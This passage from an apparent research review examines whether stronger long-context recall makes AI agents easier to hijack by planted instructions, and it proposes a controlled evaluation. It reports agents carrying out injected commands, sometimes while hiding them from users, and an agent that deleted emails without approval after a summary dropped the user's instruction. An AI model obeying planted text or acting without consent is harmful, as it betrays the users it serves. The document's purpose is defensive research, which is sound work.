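Developers also drop old tests, which makes it harder to follow attack rates over several generations of models. Anthropic has dropped a benchmark on which its models were scoring near the maximum, and OpenAI has dropped two for the same reason.

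### Do more capable models resist better?

Several studies compare attack success with general capability. General capability is a poor substitute for recall, but these studies cover more models and usually test them all in the same way.

The public competition was the largest of them. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, where the agent used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent both carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so the attack rates are higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve.

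Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models had slightly lower attack rates, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3). With 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. The competition is therefore good evidence against a strong tendency for more capable models to be more exposed, but not against a weak one.

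Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus.

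*INFUSE* also found only a weak relationship between attack rates and test scores, in this case on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning (*r* = −0.28). Its 19 models worked on long tasks in a computer terminal and came across planted instructions in files and program output. GPT-5 followed 26.3% of them, while the much smaller GPT-5-Nano followed 8.4%. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step and carried it out alongside the real task, which it completed in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

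The size of the newer GPT-5.4's improvement over GPT-5 depends on how attacks are counted. Its rate was 12.6%, much lower than GPT-5's, according to another language model that read the transcripts. When a program checked for concrete traces of an attack, such as a stolen file, the rates were 25.8% for GPT-5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the study, at 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

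The surrounding software also made a difference. *INFUSE* took attacks that had succeeded in its own simple agent software and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex with the same models and tasks. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again.

### Larger models were easier to attack in search ranking

A study of search ranking, *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), suggests the opposite. Yin, Wang and colleagues asked models to pick the passage most relevant to a search query. The attacker added text to a passage the model had not chosen, either telling the model to choose it or redefining what counted as relevant. An attack succeeded if the model then switched to that passage.

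In most settings, larger models were easier to attack. These are the success rates when the model chose among four passages and the attacker put a direct command at the end of one:

| Gemma-3 model | Attack success | Qwen3 model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 8.2% | 0.6B | 75.5% |
| 4B | 56.0% | 1.7B | 73.0% |
| 12B | 94.3% | 8B | 87.2% |
| 27B | 94.9% | 32B | 90.0% |

The trend was fairly steady for Gemma-3 but irregular for Qwen3. When the models compared two passages, attacks that redefined relevance succeeded 75.3% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.3% of the time against the next smallest.

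Part of the trend may be due to very small models being bad at the task. Yin and colleagues also had the models reorder the results of a keyword search and scored the quality of the new order from 0 to 1. The search's original order scored 0.51, while Gemma-3 1B's order scored only 0.23 without an attack. The attacks barely changed Gemma's score, but a model that ranks results this badly is hardly secure in a useful sense.

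However, models that did well on the task were not always easier to attack. Flan-T5-XL and Llama-3.1-8B both scored 0.69 without an attack. Under attack, Llama's score dropped by 0.41 on average, while Flan-T5-XL's stayed the same. In Flan-T5, unlike Llama, one part of the model reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. Yin and colleagues think this may make it less sensitive to a command at the end of a passage, but the two models were also trained differently.

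### Training against injection explains much of the disagreement

A more capable model is better at understanding and carrying out instructions, including planted ones, so it may be more exposed unless it is specifically trained to resist those. Such training can reverse the effect by teaching the model to follow the user and treat everything else as information.

The clearest evidence comes from Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, because they compared the same model before and after such training. They planted unrelated instructions in ordinary tasks and trained Llama-3.3-70B to prefer the answer to the user's task. These are some of the results:

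| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Attack success on InjecAgent, another test of agents | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| Attack success on SEP, a test of separating instructions from data | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 50.0% | 48.0% |

Attack success fell sharply while general capability barely changed. Two equally capable models would therefore differ greatly in exposure if only one had the training.

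The position of the planted text during training mattered. When it always came at the end, the model learned to ignore the last instruction it read, even if that was the user's request. Attack success on AgentDojo was zero, but the model completed only 15.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% before training. Putting the planted text at the beginning in about half of the examples fixed this, and the model completed 84.5%.

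The difference in training helps explain why the studies disagree. Most of the models in the ranking study were open models that had probably had little training against prompt injection, and the larger ones were usually more exposed. The competition and the laboratories' system cards include many commercial models whose developers work hard to prevent prompt injection, and the more capable of these often resist attacks at least as well as the smaller ones.

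This explanation has exceptions. In *INFUSE*, larger Llama and Gemma models were less exposed than smaller ones without any added defence, but Qwen2.5-32B was more exposed than the 14B version. At least 97% of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, succeeded in one set of ranking tests where it chose among two or four passages.

Training may also fail against attacks that differ from the training examples. Meta's defended 70B model was included in the public competition. Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. The model had been trained on simple, automatically generated attacks, while the competitors could keep changing theirs until one worked. Long inputs can also make the training less effective, as the *LongPIBench* results showed.

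### Why a correlation between models can't isolate recall

Suppose an older model has *R* = 0.4 and *A* × *E* = 0.20, so attacks succeed 8% of the time. Its developer then improves recall and trains the next version to resist injection, so that *R* = 0.8 and *A* × *E* = 0.05. Attacks now succeed 4% of the time. Better recall doubled the newer model's attack success rate, which would have been 2% with the old recall. But a comparison of the two versions would show better recall alongside fewer successful attacks.

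More generally, if the planted text is always in the context, then

log(success) = log *R* + log(*A* × *E*)

Fitting a straight line to log(success) against log *R* across a set of models gives a slope of

1 + Cov(log *R*, log(*A* × *E*)) / Var(log *R*)

Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance, which is negative if models with better recall tend to have a lower *A* × *E*. In this formula, doubling recall doubles attack success when nothing else changes, so the true effect is a slope of 1. In the example above, the slope is −1 because security training improved along with recall. Among models without such training, the slope could instead exceed 1 and overstate the effect, since larger models may both recall more and follow commands more readily.

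*INFUSE* shows how comparisons between models can mislead. Models that took more steps to complete the tasks when not under attack also followed more planted instructions (*r* ≈ 0.50). Within each model, however, the number of steps was unrelated to whether attacks succeeded (*r* ≈ 0). The correlation between models must therefore reflect some other difference between them, rather than longer runs giving attacks more chances.

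The 13 models in the competition came from nine companies. Adding more models from those companies would help only a little, because models from one company share much of their training data and security work. To adjust for security training, a researcher would first need a comparable measure of how much each model had received.

The injection tests also required little long-context recall. In the competition, the planted text was in the last part of the conversation, just before the agent acted. In the main ranking data, passages averaged 56 words. Nearly any current model can use text that close, so *R* was probably near 1 throughout, even for models that score below 20% on MRCR at a million tokens. Differences in long-context recall could hardly have affected these attack rates, though they might affect how models respond to an instruction planted hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.

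## How an evaluation could test the claim

Comparing two releases can't separate the effect of recall from the effects of everything else the developer changed. A better experiment would vary recall within one model, give every version the same text containing a delayed instruction, and count how often each version follows it. The testers would also ask each version about the instruction, to distinguish versions that couldn't recall it from versions that recalled it but didn't follow it.

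### Versions of one model that differ mainly in recall

Developers usually train a model to handle long inputs in a separate stage, so a natural test is to compare the model before and after that stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open family of models in which this stage comes at the end of base training, before the model learns to act as an assistant. The developers released all the intermediate checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

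The long-document training stage can raise recall a great deal. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a shared record of research on model architectures, one baseline model's score on RULER at 64,000 tokens rose from 17.5 to 57.0, and another's rose from 2.7 to 36.1. But their scores on a general set of tasks also rose, from 27.9 to 46.3 and from 26.2 to 40.5. The experiment therefore needs a control version, trained from the same starting checkpoint on the same amount of similar material cut into short pieces. If the long-document version then follows more planted instructions than the short-document version, recall is a much more likely cause.

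The control also helps account for the loss of safety training, which any further training can erode. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B succeeded more often after fine-tuning on harmless data such as maths problems. *From 128K to 4M* (2025), which extends context windows to up to 4 million tokens, notes that its recipe does not address safety alignment. A long-context version could therefore obey more planted commands simply because it had lost some of its resistance to them.

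Two checkpoints are enough for a comparison, but several with a range of recall levels would be better. Researchers would have to save them early in long-context training, because recall can level off quickly. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), RULER scores came within about a point of their final values after 30 billion tokens of this training, and another 87 billion tokens added almost nothing.

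Every checkpoint then needs the same training as an assistant, because models from different stages of this training would differ in adoption as well as recall. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, published their code and data along with a model from each stage. From the first stage to the last, their 8B model improved from 80.2% to 90.0% on a test of instruction following. It also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

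The versions should also perform equally well on short inputs. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) compared many ways of extending a context window. On a simple needle test at 4,000 tokens, most variants scored 98 or more, but one scored 49 and another scored 0. Including those two would test the effect of damage to the model rather than the effect of stronger long-context recall.

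Researchers can lower a model's recall by degrees, without retraining it, by disabling its retrieval heads. When Wu and colleagues disabled only the strongest heads, models recovered part of the needle (the text hidden in a long context), and when they disabled more, models made up the answer. Partial recall could distort the results, because a model that recalled the action but not the condition would treat a delayed instruction as an immediate one. Researchers should therefore score recall of the action and the condition separately.

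*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items in long inputs, offers a good protocol. The study selected heads on one set of inputs, disabled them on another, and compared the damage with that from disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers. Even with these controls, disabling retrieval heads may make a model reason less well and so make it worse at recognising an attack. Long-context training has different side effects, so a result that appeared both with that training and with disabled heads would be far more convincing than a result from either alone.

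Raising recall through the retrieval heads looks less useful for now. *From Interpretability to Performance* trains a model to prefer its normal answers over those it gives with its retrieval heads disabled. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a suite of long-context tasks at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.40 to 48.68, compared with 47.04 when the researchers disabled random heads instead. Its simple recall score was already 95.13 and rose only to 95.44. A change that small would probably have no visible effect on attacks.

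### Four matched items

Suppose the agent from the supplier example creates invoices with a tool that has an optional field for a coloured label. A green label is a harmless marker that a program can check for. Each run includes one of four planted items:

| Item | Where it appears | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral fact | Supplier's proposal | The supplier's catalogue has a green cover |
| Legitimate delayed request | User's message | The next invoice should have a green label |
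| Unauthorised delayed instruction | Supplier's proposal | The same request, addressed to the assistant |
| False fact | Supplier's proposal | The user's company puts green labels on its invoices |

In every case, the trigger is the user's request for an invoice. The company's settings, which the agent can look up, specify a grey label, so a green label is a mistake unless the user asked for it. The neutral fact shows how often the agent picks green by chance or because it has just read the word.

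Letting a program count the labels avoids disagreements like the one between the two counts in *INFUSE*, which averaged 19.6% and 15.4%.

Models have less reason to refuse a green label than a change of payment details, so the rates in this experiment would not predict how often a real attack succeeds. A smaller set of runs with simulated payments would show whether the effect of recall is similar when more is at stake. The wording should also vary. The generator in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* can combine its sentence patterns, connecting words, triggers and goals in almost 800,000 ways. A few hundred different scenarios would be enough here, as long as each comes in all four forms.

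*ATBench*, released in April 2026, is a good template for such matched controls because it pairs safe and unsafe runs of the same scenario. In the safe run, the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly. In the delayed cases, no new hint appears near the end. It has 503 safe and 497 unsafe runs, and its creators checked all 1,000 by hand.

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 89.5% of the unsafe runs, but its overall accuracy was 45.3% because it also flagged nearly all the safe ones. Testing it only on unsafe runs would have hidden this. The invoice experiment needs neutral facts for the same reason, since an agent that put green labels on everything would otherwise look highly exposed.

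*ATBench* can't test the claim about recall because it evaluates models that judge finished transcripts, not agents that act, and its runs average only nine turns and about 4,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues used two further checks that would also apply to the invoice experiment. A strong model had to respond correctly when the item and the trigger were next to each other, and the model had to be unable to guess the response from the trigger alone. In the invoice experiment, agents should therefore reliably follow the user's request at short range and almost never choose green when no item is present.

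### Distance, position and source

LongPIBench and the paired texts from Phan and colleagues vary length, but their attacks take effect immediately. This evaluation would place the trigger 1,000, 8,000, 32,000 or 60,000 tokens after the item, all within Olmo 3's context window of about 65,000 tokens.

If researchers always plant the item at the start of the input, increasing its distance from the end also makes the input longer, and they can't tell which change mattered. They should also vary the amount of text before the item. For example, an item 8,000 tokens from the end could appear in an input of 10,000 tokens and in one of 60,000. They should also vary whether the item comes at the front, middle or end of the supplier's proposal.

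The filler has to be equally demanding at every distance. Zhang and colleagues had a reasoning model solve a competition maths problem between a remark and its trigger. The model responded correctly to the trigger about 76% of the time after roughly 3,000 tokens of reasoning and about 40% after 50,000. Length was not the only factor, because among problems that took 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the rate was 47.1% when the model had solved the problem and 37.8% when it had failed. The effect of harder filler could therefore be mistaken for an effect of distance. The number of turns should stay constant for the same reason, and the filler should never mention labels.

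An evaluation could test the effect of source by placing the same instruction in the user's message, an uploaded document, a web page and a tool output. Only the instruction in the user's message is authorised. If a model follows the instruction equally often from all four sources, it recalls the text without taking its source into account.

### Asking in one copy and acting in another

Mittal found that reminding a model of an instruction can restore compliance, and asking about the instruction also reminds the model of it. The researchers would therefore save each session just before the trigger and continue it in three separate copies. They would ask what the session contained about green in the first copy and who said it in the second. In the third, the user would ask for an invoice.

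These copies provide the following measures:

- Cued recall is the share of question copies in which the model gives the content correctly. For an instruction, this means both the condition and the action.
- Source recall is the share in which it correctly says who wrote the item.
- The action rate is the share of invoice copies with a green label. Labels added before the trigger count separately.
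- The action rate given recall covers only sessions in which the model answered the content question correctly.
- The warning rate is the share of invoice copies in which the model refuses the planted instruction or tells the user about it.
- The authorisation gap is the action rate for the user's request minus the action rate for the unauthorised instruction.

Suppose a model recalls the unauthorised instruction in 160 of 200 sessions and acts on it in 24, including 22 of those 160. Its action rate is 24/200, or 12%, and its action rate given recall is 22/160, or about 14%. If it follows the user's request in 140 of 200 sessions, or 70%, the authorisation gap is 70 − 12 = 58 percentage points.

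An evaluation should measure warnings separately, because a model that warns the user about a planted instruction must have recalled it. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored notes, describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 came across a planted rule to recommend a particular credit card. The model told the user that the rule looked like a prompt injection and gave the file and line numbers.

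Cued recall is a poor estimate of whether the model would have remembered without being asked, as GPT-4o's missed reminders showed. The action rate for the user's own request is a better one, because a model should normally follow that request if it recalls it, so a failure to act is probably a failure of recall. In the chain *K* × *R* × *A* × *E*, with *K* = 1, this rate is roughly *R*. Dividing the action rate for the unauthorised instruction by the rate for the user's request gives an estimate of *A* × *E*, the chance that the model adopts and carries out an attacker's instruction it has recalled. In the example, this is 12/70, or 17%. The estimate assumes that the model recalls both texts equally well, which the cued questions can partly check.

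### The regression

A logistic regression can combine the results from all the versions and distances. For the unauthorised instruction, let *p* be the probability that the model acts. Then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*S* + β₂*D* + β₃*SD* + *F*

*S* is the version's recall score, its average cued recall of neutral facts across all distances, in units of ten percentage points. *D* is the number of times the distance has doubled. Both are measured relative to their averages, so β₁ is the effect of recall at a typical distance. *F* is a separate constant for each model family, so the regression compares versions only within each family.

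If the claim is true, β₁ should be positive. β₃ should be positive too, because versions should differ most at long distances, where the weaker ones fail to recall the instruction. If β₁ is positive but β₃ is close to zero, the version with better recall also obeys more at 1,000 tokens, where every version can recall the instruction. That would suggest that training changed how readily the model obeys. A negative β₁ would count against the claim, and a β₁ near zero would do so only if the confidence interval excludes any increase large enough to matter. β₂ shows whether attacks weaken with distance overall, which doesn't settle the question.

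Suppose recall rises by 40 points and the action rate goes from 10% to 15%. The odds rise from 0.111 to 0.176, a factor of 1.59. β₁, the change in log odds per ten points of recall, is then log(1.59)/4, or about 0.12, so each ten points multiplies the odds by about 1.12.

Researchers should also fit the same regression to the user's own requests, where β₁ should be clearly positive. If it isn't, the versions don't differ in the kind of recall that matters here. Researchers should leave warnings and source recall out of the main regression. Better recall may protect users by producing more warnings, and adjusting for warnings would hide that effect.

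The experiment needs several checkpoints from each of several model families, because thousands of runs on only two checkpoints would give precise results for those two but little information about models in general. The analysis also has to treat runs from the same checkpoint as related.

### How many runs it would take

The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of independent runs needed per version:

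*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two action rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 10% and 15%, the top of the fraction is about 1.714 and the bottom is 0.0025, so testing one item at one distance takes about 686 runs of each version, or 1,372 for the pair.

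Rarer actions require many more runs to test. Detecting an increase from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,750 runs per version. Many of the strongest current models obey planted commands so rarely that a test of ordinary size would not detect an effect of better recall, even if it raised the rate by half.

Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, because some scenarios are easy for the attacker and others are nearly hopeless. With *m* runs per scenario and a correlation ρ between them, the required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.2 give a factor of 2.8, or about 1,920 runs per version. Running each of 686 scenarios once would take far fewer runs. Using the same scenarios for both versions also helps, since a hard scenario then affects both.

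Detecting an interaction, where recall matters five points more at one distance than at another, takes roughly four times as many runs as detecting a five-point difference at a single distance. For two versions, that is about 5,500 runs in total.

### How three outcomes would read

Suppose long-context training doubles the rate at which a model follows the user's delayed requests, from 35% to 70%. These are three invented sets of results, with 686 runs per version for each item:

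| Outcome | Unauthorised instruction followed | Warnings | Estimated *A* × *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | 10% → 20% | 5% → 10% | 0.29 → 0.29 |
| Exposure stays flat | 10% → 10% | 5% → 25% | 0.29 → 0.14 |
| Exposure falls | 10% → 4% | 5% → 40% | 0.29 → 0.06 |

If exposure rises as in the first row, the claim is right for this model. The model recalls twice as much and treats what it recalls exactly as before, so attacks succeed twice as often.

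In the flat case, the model still recalls more of the planted instructions, but the share of recalled instructions it obeys falls by half, so the two changes cancel out. With 686 runs per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points, so this result would rule out a doubling but not a rise from 10% to 12%.

If exposure falls, the larger number of warnings suggests that the model is using what it recalls to protect the user. If source recall also rose from 40% to 80%, the model may not have followed the instruction because it recalled that the text came from the supplier. If source recall stayed at 40%, the added training probably changed the model's behaviour in some other way, and the short-document control might show the same drop in exposure.

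Results for false facts could differ from results for commands. A version that obeyed no more commands but used the supplier's false fact twice as often would still be more exposed, and its warning rate might not change.

### Ceilings, test awareness and adaptive attackers

An easy cued test could give two versions of a model the same near-perfect score even if one is much better at remembering unprompted. Attack rates can also hide differences, since some models follow unauthorised instructions almost every time and others never do. Evaluators should therefore run a small pilot to find scenarios in which the weaker version recalls perhaps 30 to 60% of the items and acts on 5 to 40% of the unauthorised instructions.

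Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave more carefully than usual. Planted text is often recognisable. In the case from *Bad Memory*, Claude pointed out that a rule about finance was in a file meant for general behaviour, that it contradicted another rule, and that its emphatic wording was typical of injected instructions. Better recall makes such comparisons easier because the model can draw on more of the context. If the model then concludes that it is being tested, measured exposure could fall as recall improves, even though real users would be no safer.

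Realistic material helps keep a model from suspecting a test. Three graduate students rated a sample of *ATBench* runs at 4.09 out of 5 for realism on average, though a model might notice things that they missed. The researchers could also continue each session in a separate copy and ask the model there whether the session looks like a test. If one version suspects a test much more often than another, their action rates are not directly comparable. Dropping the runs in which a model suspected a test would not fix this, because the version with better recall would lose more runs and the remaining runs would no longer be matched. Rewriting the scenarios until both versions suspect a test about equally often is slower but safer.

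Fixed wording can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers keep changing their text until something works. Liu and colleagues found that text optimised by an algorithm was a stronger threat than hand-written text, and a single optimised trigger worked well across many inputs. The experiment should include an automated attacker with the same number of attempts against each version of the model. The researchers would then test the attacker's best text on new scenarios and on every version, including those it was not developed on. If recall has no effect with fixed wording but raises the action rate with tuned wording, better recall mainly helps attackers who tune their text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* states that its detector is not hardened against attackers who adapt to it, so a defended agent needs this test as well.

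### Compaction as a separate condition

All of these runs keep the full text in the context. Compaction needs its own test because the model writes the summary before it knows what the user will ask. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) includes in its definition that the summary can't depend on the later question. A model that would easily find the supplier's line when asked for an invoice may leave that line out of a summary because nothing yet suggests that the line will matter.

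*Lost in Context Compaction* provides a suitable design. It measured how often a model complied with a user's instruction in four conditions: the full history with the instruction, the full history without it, a summary of the history with it, and a summary with the instruction added back at the end. The last three give a measure called effective retention:

(compliance with the summary − compliance without the instruction) / (compliance with the instruction added back − compliance without the instruction)

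If a model complies 40% of the time without the instruction, 55% with the summary and 90% with the instruction added back, effective retention is (55 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 30%. The same four conditions would work for the supplier's line, measuring the action rate instead of compliance.

The summaries in that study kept only 17% of the users' instructions on average. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. Restating the instruction lowered the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the missing instruction explained much of the problem but not all.

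Compaction may be more likely to drop the user's rules than an attacker's instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A planted instruction written as an unfinished task might survive for the same reason. In a separate test, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The experiment should therefore measure action rates after one compaction and after several.

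Researchers should also check whether the summaries still mention the supplier. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of coding agents, points out that a summary restates earlier text in a different voice, which can change what seems settled or important. It also notes that an agent has little reason to look for removed text if nothing indicates that text is missing. Some agents tell the model that they have replaced the earlier conversation with a summary, and some can search the original, so researchers would need to keep both features the same across versions.
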